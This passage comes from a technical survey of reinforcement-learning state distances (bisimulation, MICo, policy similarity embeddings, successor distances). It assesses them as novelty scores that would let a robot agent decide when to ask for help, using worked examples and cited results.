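The distance of 0 in the top row correctly bounds the difference in value, because a robot that always turns left does equally well at both junctions. But it gives no information about the right turn. A robot that treats $t$ like $s$ would conclude that both turns are equally good at $t$, and it would lose 11 if it turned right. The earlier bound on the value lost by borrowing an action does not apply here, because it relied on comparing the states under every action. Junction $t$ is safe only for a robot that always turns left, not for one that explores or whose steering sometimes fails.

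*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) shows that the all-action metric can fail to bound the difference in value between two states under a policy that is not optimal. It is therefore not simply a more conservative version of the on-policy metric. Suppose two corridors are identical except for their wallpaper, and in both of them braking earns 1, steering earns 0, and the episode then ends. The all-action distance between them is zero. If the policy responds to the wallpaper by braking in one corridor and steering in the other, their values differ by 1. The on-policy distance is also 1, so it does bound the difference.

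### Pairing the next states at random

The on-policy metric still requires a transport problem for every pair of states, and estimates of transport costs from sampled transitions are generally biased. The MICo distance (short for "matching under independent couplings") avoids both difficulties. It draws a next state $s'$ from $s$ and a next state $x'$ from $x$ independently, and averages the distance between them:

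$$U_\pi(s,x) = |R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(x)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U_\pi(s',x')\big]$$

Computing this distance doesn't require finding an optimal transport plan, which reduces the computation by a factor of about the number of states. Working with one policy reduces it further by a factor of the number of actions. An agent can also learn the distance from experience, much as it learns a value function. It takes one recorded step from $s$ and one from $x$, and moves its estimate of $U_\pi(s,x)$ a little toward the difference between the two rewards, plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate of the distance between the two next states.

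Independent pairing is one of the possible transport plans, so the average distance under it is at least the minimum over all plans. The MICo distance is therefore at least as large as the on-policy bisimulation distance, and it still bounds the difference in $V^\pi$. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) shows that these two distances are the ends of a family. The distances in between use partly random transport plans, which makes them faster to compute than exact optimal transport, and they all also bound the difference in $V^\pi$.

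The drawback of independent pairing is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Let $m$ be a state that earns nothing now and leads with equal chance to one of two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. One pays 1 at every step and the other pays 0. With a discount of 0.9, these two absorbing states are $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ apart. Two independent draws from $m$ end in different absorbing states half the time, so

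$$U_\pi(m,m) = 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 4.5$$

The on-policy bisimulation distance from $m$ to itself is zero, because the optimal transport plan leaves all the probability where it is. Castro and colleagues call a distance like MICo a diffuse metric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but a state's distance to itself can be greater than zero and reflects how unpredictable the state's future is.

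This is a problem for a novelty score, because the distance from $m$ to its own recordings is 4.5 even if the robot has recorded $m$ a thousand times. A state $w$ that gives no reward and always leads to the absorbing state with reward 0 is also at distance 4.5 from $m$. If the data contain only $m$, then $m$ and $w$ get the same novelty score, although $w$ is new and has value 0 while $m$ has value 4.5.

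A state can even be closer to another state than to itself. If $y$ leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.2 and to the other state otherwise, its distance to itself is $0.9 \times 0.32 \times 10 = 2.88$, but its distance to $w$ is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$.

More data cannot solve the problem. The triangle inequality gives $U_\pi(m,m) \le 2\,U_\pi(m,x)$ for every state $x$, so the score of $m$ cannot fall below 2.25. A threshold below 2.25 would always raise a false alarm at $m$, and a higher one would miss value differences of up to 2.25 between states whose futures are entirely predictable.

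### Subtracting the self-distance

An obvious remedy is to subtract the part of the distance that comes from each state's own randomness. This gives the reduced MICo distance:

$$\Pi U_\pi(s,x) = U_\pi(s,x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(U_\pi(s,s) + U_\pi(x,x)\big)$$

Every state is now at distance zero from itself, so any state in the data has a novelty score of zero. But the reduced distance is no longer an upper bound on the difference in value. Between $m$ and $w$ it is $4.5 - 2.25 = 2.25$, half the difference in their values. Castro and colleagues prove that the bound can fail with a different two-state example, in which the values differ by about 1.8 and the reduced distance is about 1.29. They also compared the distances on randomly generated MDPs. On average, the reduced distance was still larger than the difference in value, and closer to it than either the full MICo distance or the on-policy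 bisimulation metric. However, the bound can fail for some pairs of states even when it holds on average.

The shortfall is worst for rare hazards. Suppose one state always leads to a good outcome, and another leads to a bad outcome with probability $q$ and to the same good outcome otherwise. Let $L$ be the discounted difference in value between the outcomes, and suppose that each outcome pays a constant reward forever. The values of the two states then differ by $qL$, and so does the full MICo distance. The risky state's distance to itself is $2q(1-q)L$. Subtracting half of that leaves

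$$qL - q(1-q)L = q^2 L$$

With a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the reduced distance is only one hundredth of the difference in value. A robot that uses it as a novelty score could easily miss a floor where its brakes occasionally fail, even with a perfect model of that floor.

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, explain what kind of object the reduced distance is. They start from similarity instead of distance. A kernel is a similarity score that works like an inner product between vectors, and theirs satisfies, for rewards between −1 and 1,

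$$k_\pi(s,x) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(x)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[k_\pi(s',x')\big]$$

Any kernel assigns each state a point in some space, and the squared distance between the points for states $s$ and $x$ is $k_\pi(s,s) + k_\pi(x,x) - 2k_\pi(s,x)$. The kernel paper proves that this equals the reduced MICo distance, so the reduced distance is never negative, which was not known before.

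Vectors with a moderate number of dimensions can therefore also represent the distance approximately, which matters for neural networks because they compare embeddings. For a million distinguishable states, vectors with about 440 dimensions can approximate every reduced distance to within 50%. Many other metrics cannot be represented exactly in Euclidean space, however many dimensions the vectors have.

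Because the reduced distance is a squared distance, it can violate the triangle inequality. Let $v$ be a state with reward 0 that always leads to the absorbing state with reward 1. The reduced distances from $w$ to $m$ and from $m$ to $v$ are both 2.25, but the distance from $w$ to $v$ is 9. The square roots are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which satisfy the inequality. Taking the root does not change which stored state is nearest, so a novelty score can use either version as long as the threshold is on the same scale.

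The kernel paper also gives a value bound for the reduced distance, with an extra term for random rewards, but the term as printed is too small. For $m$ and $w$ the term is 0.25, so the bound would limit the difference in value to 2.5, when the actual difference is 4.5. The term counts only how much the rewards of two independent draws differ on the next step, but in this example the difference persists forever. Adding back half of each state's self-distance gives a valid bound, but it also restores the full MICo distance. With independent pairing, an agent has to choose between a score of zero for states it has recorded and a guarantee about value.

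### Why scores and thresholds go stale

An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, and every on-policy distance changes with it. Suppose the robot has recorded junction $s$ but not $t$, and asks for help when the novelty score exceeds 1. It will treat $t$ as familiar until the policy turns right more than 1 time in 11. It will then ask for help, although neither the building nor the data has changed. If the robot updates its scores more slowly than its policy, it may ask too late. Computing the scores for a new policy before acting on it would be safer.

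The scale of the distances changes too. Liao, Zhang and Yu show in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that no on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference in average reward between any two states, divided by $1-\gamma$. An untrained robot that never delivers a parcel and never crashes earns zero everywhere, so all its distances are zero and every state looks familiar. Once the robot's average rewards range from 0 to 1, distances can reach 10 at a discount of 0.9. A threshold chosen early in training may therefore be useless later.

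Kemertas and Jepson study what happens when an agent updates its metric and its policy in turn. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Approximate the on-policy metric for the current policy.
2. Group states that are close under that metric.
3. Estimate the value of the policy on the groups.
4. Change the policy to favor the actions that look best.

"Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics" proves a limit on how far the policies its procedure produces can be from optimal in the long run. Earlier work had assumed that the policy improves at every round, but this result holds even if the policy goes back and forth. The paper also proves an upper bound on the difference between two policies' metrics, based on how much the policies differ. It uses this bound to design a version of the procedure that moves only part of the way toward the new policy in each round and has better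 performance guarantees.

A rough limit on the change in the metric follows directly from its equation. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the policy update moves at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability from some actions to others. The average reward in each state then changes by at most $\delta$, and at most $\delta$ of the next-state probability moves, over a distance of no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest change in any distance, then

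$$\Delta \le 2\delta + \gamma\Big(\Delta + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

No novelty score can change by more than $\Delta$ either. At a discount of 0.9 the limit is $200\delta$, so to guarantee that no score changes by more than 0.3, each update could shift at most 0.15% of the policy's probability. Most updates will change the distances far less than this limit, but an agent that relies on old scores for many updates has no useful guarantee.

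### Rewards from older policies

Learning agents usually train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that includes many from older policies. Castro and colleagues prove that the sampled MICo update converges to the correct distance for a policy if the transitions come from that policy. But when they train neural networks, they draw pairs of transitions from the replay buffer, so the network learns something closer to the distance for a mixture of past policies than to the distance for the current one.

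The mismatch can make the learned distance too large or too small. If half the recorded turns at junction $t$ went right but the current policy always turns left, the network learns a distance of 5.5 between the junctions instead of 0, which may cause a false alarm. If all the recorded turns went left but the current policy always turns right, the network learns a distance of 0 instead of 11, and the robot misses the hazard. Castro and colleagues note that standard corrections for data from other policies could also work for MICo.

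The problem is easier when the policy of interest stays the same. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one fixed target policy would perform, using data that other policies collected. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (Pavse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called KROPE, which builds on the kernel view and on ROPE, an earlier method by Pavse and Hanna. KROPE compares state-action pairs instead of states alone. The similarity of two pairs depends on their recorded rewards and on the similarity of the pairs that follow, where the next actions come from the target policy. Which policy chose the recorded action doesn't matter, because KROPE compares the rewards for that particular action, not rewards averaged over a policy's actions.

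Pavse and colleagues tested how well the resulting representations support value estimates on 13 datasets from simulated robot tasks. Training the representation only to predict the target policy's returns produced enormous errors, which they count as divergence, on 10 of the datasets. ROPE diverged on 5 and KROPE on 3. These results are encouraging for value estimation, but the errors are averages over the states where episodes begin, so we can learn little from them about how well the distances work in unusual states.

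The theory also assumes that the data cover every action the target policy might take in every state. In the left-right example, if the target policy turns right at $t$, the data must include right turns at $t$. This is a serious limitation for a novelty score, since the states that matter most are those without such data. KROPE also pairs next states independently, so its value bound includes an additive constant, like the one in the kernel paper.

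### What averaging over actions can hide

The on-policy metric compares average rewards, so it can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose turning left or right earns 1 at one junction, while at another, left earns 11 and right earns −9. A policy that picks each turn half the time averages 1 at both junctions, and if the episode then ends, the distance between them is zero. The metric is still fine for estimating the policy's value, but it is poor at detecting dangers such as the −9 for turning right.

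Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to this averaging. They propose to take the difference between rewards first and average afterward:

$$U_\pi(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\,|R(s,a) - R(x,b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U_\pi(s',x')\big]\Big]$$

The two junctions are 10 apart under this revised metric, which is never smaller than the MICo distance and still bounds the difference in $V^\pi$. In their experiments, though, Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed discount with a weight that the network learns, and the bound may not hold if that weight falls below the true discount.

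The revised metric has the same weakness as MICo, because the random choice of action now adds to a state's distance to itself. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their objection with two states that have the same rewards and equivalent next states, and differ only in the name of one action. The revised distance between them is positive, but each state is just as far from itself as from the other, so the distance comes from the policy's randomness, not from any difference between the states. The junction example is more convincing. The junction with a reward of 11 or −9 is 10 away from itself, and subtracting half of this from its distance to the junction where the reward is always 1 still leaves 5.

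It is also unclear how much the new reward term helps in practice. Zhang and colleagues improved on two existing methods, including MICo, in all nine tasks of a simulated control benchmark, using three random seeds per task. But the sampled MICo update already compares individual rewards, so it effectively learns the revised distance when rewards depend on the action. Two years earlier, Liao and colleagues tested a version of MICo with essentially the same definition on eight tasks, with ten seeds each, and found no substantial improvement. The gains Zhang and colleagues reported may therefore come more from the learned weight or other training details. When they removed either the learned weight or the network that represents state-action pairs on three of their tasks, performance fell in most cases.

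The revision does not reflect the danger of actions that the policy avoids. It again gives a distance of $11p$ between junctions $s$ and $t$, because every action earns 1 at $s$ and no action earns more than 1 at $t$. Under a policy that always turns left, the distance is still zero.

### Distances that do not depend on the policy

Another way to keep scores from going stale is to return to comparing states under every action, but with a distance that an agent can learn from samples. Liao and colleagues define one, which they call the conservative state discrepancy. It pairs next states independently, as MICo does, but takes the worst action as the original bisimulation metric does:

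$$D(s,x) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(x,a)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[D(s',x')\big] \Big)$$

Here $s'$ and $x'$ are independent draws after taking action $a$ in both states. The distance between the two junctions is 11 under every policy, so a threshold means the same thing throughout training. No distance can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, divided by $1-\gamma$. A version for state-action pairs bounds the difference between the pairs' optimal values, so it again gives some assurance about borrowing actions.

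Finding the worst action is difficult when there are infinitely many, such as every possible steering angle. Liao and colleagues train a second network to propose the action that makes two states look most different, just as some agents train a network to propose the highest-value action. Agents trained with this distance did better overall on the eight control tasks than those trained with MICo, although earlier researchers had suspected that such pessimism would hinder learning.

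A policy-independent distance can still be nonzero between a state and itself. State $m$ offers no choice of action, so its distance to itself is still 4.5. Liao and colleagues prove that their distance is a pseudometric only when transitions are deterministic. The maximum also makes the distance depend on actions the agent may never have tried. A robot that has always turned left at $t$ has no record of the −10, so its network has to estimate the reward for turning right there without data. The on-policy distance for a policy that always turns left does not require that estimate.

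## Can agreement about which actions to take show that a state is familiar?

Two warehouse corridors can require exactly the same driving even though a delivery earns a reward of 1 in one and 3 in the other. Any distance based on rewards separates them. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) proposed the policy similarity metric, which ignores rewards and compares the optimal actions in two states and in the states that follow.

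### Comparing actions instead of rewards

The metric has the same form as the on-policy bisimulation metric, with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ as the policy and a difference between action choices in place of the difference between rewards:

$$d^*(x,y) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P_{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x),\, P_{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

With a finite set of actions, DIST is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the policy chooses each action with the same probability in both states and 1 if it never chooses the same action in both. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Agarwal and colleagues use the difference between the policy's mean actions. Taking means can hide differences, which was also Zhang and colleagues' objection to averaging rewards. For example, a policy that swerves left half the time and right half the time in one state has the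 same mean action as in a state where it drives straight. As with bisimulation, exactly one distance satisfies the definition if DIST is bounded.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference from bisimulation with two tasks of two steps each. Suppose the robot must drive forward and then unload in each of two corridors, and each correct step gives a reward of 1 in one corridor and 3 in the other. At a discount of 0.9, the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two starting states is $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. The distance from the start of the low-reward corridor to the unloading point of the high-reward one is $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$. At the start of the low-reward corridor, a robot that copied the action from the nearest state in the other corridor would try to unload when it should drive. Under the policy similarity metric, the two starting states are at distance 0 and the mismatched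 pair is at least 1 apart.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose an agent knows the optimal policy for one environment and enters another. In each new state $y$ it copies the action choice of the nearest known state $\tilde{x}_y$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the resulting policy and $Y_t$ is the state it reaches after $t$ steps from $y$, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \text{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(Y_t), \pi^*(Y_t)\big)\Big] \le \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, d^*(\tilde{x}_y, y)$$

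where TV is the total variation distance. The left side is a discounted count of wrong choices. At a discount of 0.9 the count cannot exceed 10 and the multiplier is 19, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. At distance zero the copied policy is optimal. On-policy bisimulation offers no such assurance, because it can put two states at distance zero when they pay equally well for different actions.

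The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not how much value each one loses. If the best and worst actions in a state never differ in value by more than $G$, the expected loss is at most $G$ times the bound.

The conditions are strict. Each environment must have a single optimal policy, and the search for the nearest state must cover the whole known environment, or at least include the states that the optimal policy would visit next from each stored state. Computing $d^*$ also requires the optimal policy in the new environment, which is why Agarwal and colleagues call the copying scheme impractical. They use the theorem to justify a way of training networks instead.

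### Training the embedding

The training method produces policy similarity embeddings. It starts from optimal trajectories in pairs of training tasks and computes the distance between every state in one and every state in the other. It then turns distances into similarities, $\Gamma(x,y) = e^{-d^*(x,y)/\beta}$. For each state $y$, the most similar state $\tilde{x}_y$ in the other trajectory becomes its partner, and the remaining states $x'$ serve as contrasts. With $s(x,y)$ for the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $\lambda$ for a scaling constant, the network minimizes

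$$-\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{x}_y,y)\, e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x}_y,y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde{x}_y,y)\, e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x}_y,y)} + \sum_{x'} \big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\, e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

This loss pulls partners together and pushes contrasts away. The factor $1-\Gamma$ weakens the push on contrasts that call for nearly the same behavior as $y$. The network minimizes this loss alongside its ordinary loss for learning to act.

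The embedding doesn't reproduce the distances. Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$ in their main experiment, so two states at a distance of 0.1 have a similarity of about 0.00005, and two states at a distance of 5 have a similarity of practically zero. Training treats both pairs as entirely dissimilar. A novelty score computed from this embedding might separate matching behavior from mismatched behavior, but the size of the score would mean little, and the theorem would not apply to it.

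### The jumping task

The main experiment used a small video game from *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018). A block moves right one pixel at a time and must jump at one exact position to clear an obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues varied the obstacle's position (26 options) and the floor's height (11 options), for 286 tasks in total. They trained a network on 18 tasks and tested it on the other 268. Each training trajectory contains a single jump, so the training data included only 18 examples of the action that matters most.

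The training tasks formed a wide grid (to test interpolation), a narrow grid (to test extrapolation), or a random selection. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over 100 runs. RandConv augments the data by randomly altering the colors and textures of the images. Bisimulation transfer uses the exact metric to copy actions between states, and it had access to the true rewards and dynamics of the test tasks.

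| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| RandConv | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| RandConv + on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| RandConv + policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The wide-grid figures may be slightly too high for every method, because the 54 unseen tasks used for tuning must be among the 268 test tasks. The gain over RandConv alone is still large, but it depended on the contrastive loss as much as on the metric. When Agarwal and colleagues instead trained the network to match policy similarity distances directly with Euclidean distances, it solved only 17.5% of the wide-grid tasks, far fewer than with no metric.

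A variant with colored obstacles is more relevant to novelty scores. The agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. RandConv, which trained the network to ignore color, solved 6.2% of the red test tasks, while policy similarity embeddings without augmentation solved 37.9%. The metric preserved color differences because the right action depended on them.

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, studied the game with 140 tasks. A linear model predicted the correct action from a pretrained network's features with 100% accuracy, but agents that kept those features fixed did badly on new tasks. Further training of the features raised the share of a state's five nearest neighbors with the same correct action from 91.41% to 98.75%. The share was 82.98% even with an untrained network, probably in part because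 moving right is correct in nearly every state. Agreement on the most common action is therefore weak evidence that a state is familiar.

### Sharing the randomness

The jumping game is deterministic. In random environments, the sampled version of the policy similarity metric pairs next states independently, as MICo does, so a state can again be at a positive distance from itself. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, remove this bias by using the same random numbers for both states. If one draw decides whether the robot slips in $x$, the same draw decides whether it slips in $y$. The distance is then

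$$d(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[G(x,a,y,b) + \gamma\, d(x',y')\big]$$

where the shared noise $\epsilon$ determines the actions $a$ and $b$ and the next states $x'$ and $y'$. $G$ can be any distance between state-action pairs, including a difference in rewards or in mean actions. Two copies of the same state always get the same action and the same next state, so every sample of a state's distance to itself is zero. State $m$ from the MICo example, which was 4.5 away from itself, is now at distance 0.

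Sharing noise finds the optimal transport plan if the coordinates of the next state vary independently and the distance is a sum of suitable terms for each coordinate. Otherwise, the result is an upper bound on the optimal transport distance. Random events in the real world can't be repeated on request, so Bertran and colleagues draw next states from a learned model. In a new state, the distance is only as good as that model's predictions there.

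They tested the method on six simulated control tasks with moving cameras and background videos that the agent had not seen in training. The action-based version scored higher on average than the uncorrected policy similarity embeddings in four of the six tasks, but the differences were mostly about as large as the spread across five seeds. Correcting a reward-based distance helped more, raising the score from 132 to 735 in a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup. Neither correction helped in a driving simulator, where the agent with no behavioral distance scored 168 and the one with the entangled action-based distance scored 148.

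Bertran and colleagues also looked up nearest neighbors for a simulated walker across ten episodes. The matches showed similar body positions despite different backgrounds and camera angles. Computing a novelty score requires this kind of lookup, but the test consisted of example images from a task the agent had practiced.

### The cliff road

When the policy similarity metric is used as a novelty score, a state counts as familiar if the best actions from it, now and later, match those from some stored state. Suppose a car can drive straight or swerve. On a wide road, driving straight earns 1 per step, while swerving earns 0 and lets the trip continue. On a road beside a cliff, driving straight also earns 1 per step, but swerving earns -100 and ends the trip. Driving straight is always best on both roads, so the policy similarity distance between them is zero.

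With a discount of 0.9 and no accidental swerves, both roads are worth 10. If the car swerves by accident once in 100 steps, the wide road is still worth 9.9, but the cliff road is worth about −0.1.

| Distance | Wide road to cliff road |
|---|---|
| Policy similarity metric | 0 |
| On-policy bisimulation, driver never slips | 0 |
| On-policy bisimulation, driver slips once in 100 steps | 10.0 |
| Bisimulation over all actions | 109 |

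If the accidents count as part of the environment's transitions, the policy similarity distance can rise, but only to about 0.8. The limit would be the same if the penalty for the fall were a million, because the metric doesn't use the penalty. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) analyzes a safer rule, which groups two states only if every action has a similar optimal value in both. That rule would separate the roads, since swerving is worth 9 on one and −100 on the other.

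The example depends on the actions available. If the car can slow down and is less likely to slip at low speed, an optimal driver may slow down beside the cliff, and the distance then becomes positive. The metric can therefore detect dangers that change what a good driver does, probably including many real ones. It misses dangers that leave the best action unchanged but make failing to carry it out more harmful.

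A policy can also choose different actions in states that have no important differences. A robot may pass a pillar on either side, and if its policy goes left in one corridor and right in an identical one, the distance is at least 1. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) describes two levels of the video game Climber with nearly identical underlying states and values. The same trained policy's actions in the two levels differed by an average total variation distance of 0.44. In the paper's tests on 16 games with a fixed dataset, grouping observations by predicted future rewards worked better overall than policy similarity embeddings.

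Some exploration bonuses add a policy difference to a reward-based distance, but they still require knowing the right action.

### Who supplies the right action?

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of ways to group states, with bisimulation as the finest and grouping by optimal action as the coarsest. The coarsest grouping is attractive because it gives the smallest MDP that still preserves the optimal policy. But *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes forming these groups after solving for that policy, so an agent that is unsure what to do in a new state cannot group it this way.

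The agent could use its own policy in place of the optimal one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the error in the distance is then at most the sum of two terms, one for each state, that measure how far the agent's policy is from optimal from that state onward. The term for the familiar state may be small, but the term for the new state is unknown. A robot that brakes as late on ice as on a dry floor may again compute a distance of zero between them, while the true distance is at least 1 if the optimal policy brakes earlier on ice.

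In the jumping task, the embeddings worked nearly as well when Agarwal and colleagues computed the distances from a policy that took the wrong action 40% of the time. With two actions and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, states that call for different actions still differ by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and states that call for the same action differ by zero. The ranking of distances therefore stays the same until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, where performance did fall. This gives limited reassurance about an unsure agent, which is more likely to be consistently wrong in particular places. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) also replaces the optimal policy with the agent's latest one, and assumes that it keeps getting closer to optimal. This assumption is plausible where the agent trains, but not in states it has never visited.

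A trained encoder can place a new image among the stored ones without the correct action as input, but it must then correctly predict which behavior the image requires. On the narrow grid, the solved tasks were close to the training tasks, even with augmentation.

Expert demonstrations give the agent good actions for computing distances between recorded states, but they don't cover the new state. Skilled drivers, for example, rarely demonstrate what happens after a swerve. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) argues that optimal behavior in unseen states isn't guaranteed if the examples don't cover the whole problem, and that researchers can't always check whether demonstrations are optimal.

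A mentor can supply the missing action, but one action determines only the first term of the recursion. If transitions are deterministic and the mentor's actions match a stored optimal trajectory for $n$ steps, the distance could still be as large as $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.9, the mentor would have to match for 28 steps before the theorem guaranteed anything. The agent was supposed to use the score to decide whether to request help, but by then it would already have received that help. The agent could still use the comparison afterward to decide whether similar states need another request. But a mentor who never makes a mistake would drive straight beside the cliff for all 28 steps, and the agent would record the road as familiar.

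## Can the number of steps between states measure novelty?

To count the steps between two states, the agent only needs recordings that show which states followed which, not a reward or a mentor who knows the right action. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) bases an exploration method on this idea. An observation counts as novel if it takes more than a few steps to reach from the observations the agent remembers, and the agent earns a bonus for finding it.

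The method addresses a flaw in earlier curiosity bonuses, which rewarded an agent for whatever it failed to predict. If the agent had a television with random channels, it could collect these bonuses forever by switching channels. Under this method, switching earns no bonus because each new picture is only one step from the last.

### Judging whether two observations are close

The agent has no map, so it trains a network to estimate closeness. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding of 512 numbers. A second network, the comparator, takes two embeddings and outputs the probability that the observations are within $k$ steps of each other. The training pairs come from recorded sequences, with pairs at most $k$ steps apart as positive examples and pairs separated by more than a fixed multiple of $k$ as negative ones. The method skips the pairs in between to keep the two classes distinct.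 In the main experiments, $k$ was 5, with each action repeated four times.

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. At every step, the comparator checks the current observation against up to 200 stored embeddings, and $C$ is the 90th percentile of its outputs. The bonus is $\alpha(\beta - C)$, where $\alpha$ sets its size and $\beta$ (0.5 for episodes of fixed length) is the value of $C$ above which it becomes negative. The agent stores the observation only if the bonus exceeds a threshold. If it stored every observation, the previous one would always be in memory, and no observation would ever count as novel.

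Taking the maximum of the outputs would match the novelty score, because only the nearest stored observation would count. Savinov and colleagues didn't use the maximum because one mistaken output could make a new place look familiar. In their method, when the memory is full, about 20 stored observations must look close to the current one before it counts as familiar.

In 3D mazes with no task reward, agents with this bonus scored 475 on a measure of the area they covered, while agents using the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 191. Agents rewarded for prediction errors scored 72, because they learned to keep firing their weapon, which changed what they saw. The bonus was less effective when Savinov and colleagues filled a quarter of the view with random images. In a maze with very rare rewards, the score fell from 24.7 to between 7.4 and 13.8, depending on how the images changed.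 Agents without a bonus scored between 6.1 and 8.7 under the same conditions.

### Distances when transitions are random

The comparator only separates near from far. A graded distance needs a number of steps, but with random transitions that number varies from one attempt to the next. The hitting time $H^\pi(s,g)$ is the number of steps an agent following policy $\pi$ takes to first reach $g$ from $s$. Averaging it gives a single distance, but the average can be infinite even when the agent usually reaches $g$ quickly. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches its charger in 5 steps 99% of the time and otherwise gets stuck forever. Its average hitting time is infinite, just as it would be if the charger did not exist.

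*Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) describes an earlier definition that averages the number of steps only over episodes in which the agent visited both states. This average is finite, but it ignores episodes in which the agent failed to reach the second state, and it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose that one time in 100 the robot goes from $s$ to $w$ in one step and then from $w$ to $g$ in one more. Otherwise it takes a 100-step route to $g$ that avoids $w$. The distances from $s$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $g$ are both 1, but the distance from $s$ to $g$ is about 99.

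Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, solve both problems with the successor distance. It starts from the discounted chance of finding the agent in $g$ at some later time:

$$p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P^\pi(s_k = g \mid s_0 = s)$$

The successor distance compares this chance for an agent that starts in $g$ with the chance for one that starts in $s$, under the policy that makes the distance smallest:

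$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g) = \min_\pi \log \frac{p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid g)}{p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid s)}$$

An agent that starts in $s$ must first arrive in $g$. From then on its prospects are those of an agent that started there, discounted by $\gamma^H$. Hence $p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H^\pi(s,g)}]\, p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid g)$, and the distance simplifies to

$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g) = \min_\pi \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H^\pi(s,g)}\big]\Big)$$

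If the trip always takes $n$ steps, the distance is $n \log(1/\gamma)$, so dividing by $\log(1/\gamma)$ converts any successor distance into steps. A trip that never ends contributes $\gamma^\infty = 0$, rather than infinity, to the average. At a discount of 0.9, the charger is 5.1 steps away, barely more than if the robot never got stuck. The distance is infinite only if the agent has no chance of reaching $g$.

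The triangle inequality holds because the agent can always travel from $s$ to $g$ through $w$. The discount factors for the two legs multiply, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$ for the best route from $s$ to $g$ is at least the product of the averages for the two legs. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the fixed policy in the example above, the three distances become roughly 45, 1 and 46 steps.

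An agent can learn the distance by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs of a state and a later state from shuffled ones. The raw scores give a state a nonzero distance to itself, as MICo does. Myers and colleagues subtract this self-distance, and unlike the reduced MICo distance, the result still satisfies the triangle inequality. In a navigation test with recordings of four kinds of paths, agents using the distance reached about 80% of their goals, compared with around 50% for the best earlier method. They could travel between places that never appeared on the same recorded path. This matters for a novelty score too, because the nearest stored state may come from a different path than the one the agent is on.

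### Distances that depend on direction

The successor distance is a quasimetric, which is a metric without the symmetry requirement, so the distance from $s$ to $g$ may differ from the distance from $g$ to $s$. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the lowest cost of getting from any state to any other is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the lowest cost in some MDP.

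Their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, uses a network whose outputs satisfy the triangle inequality by construction. If every step costs 1, training solves

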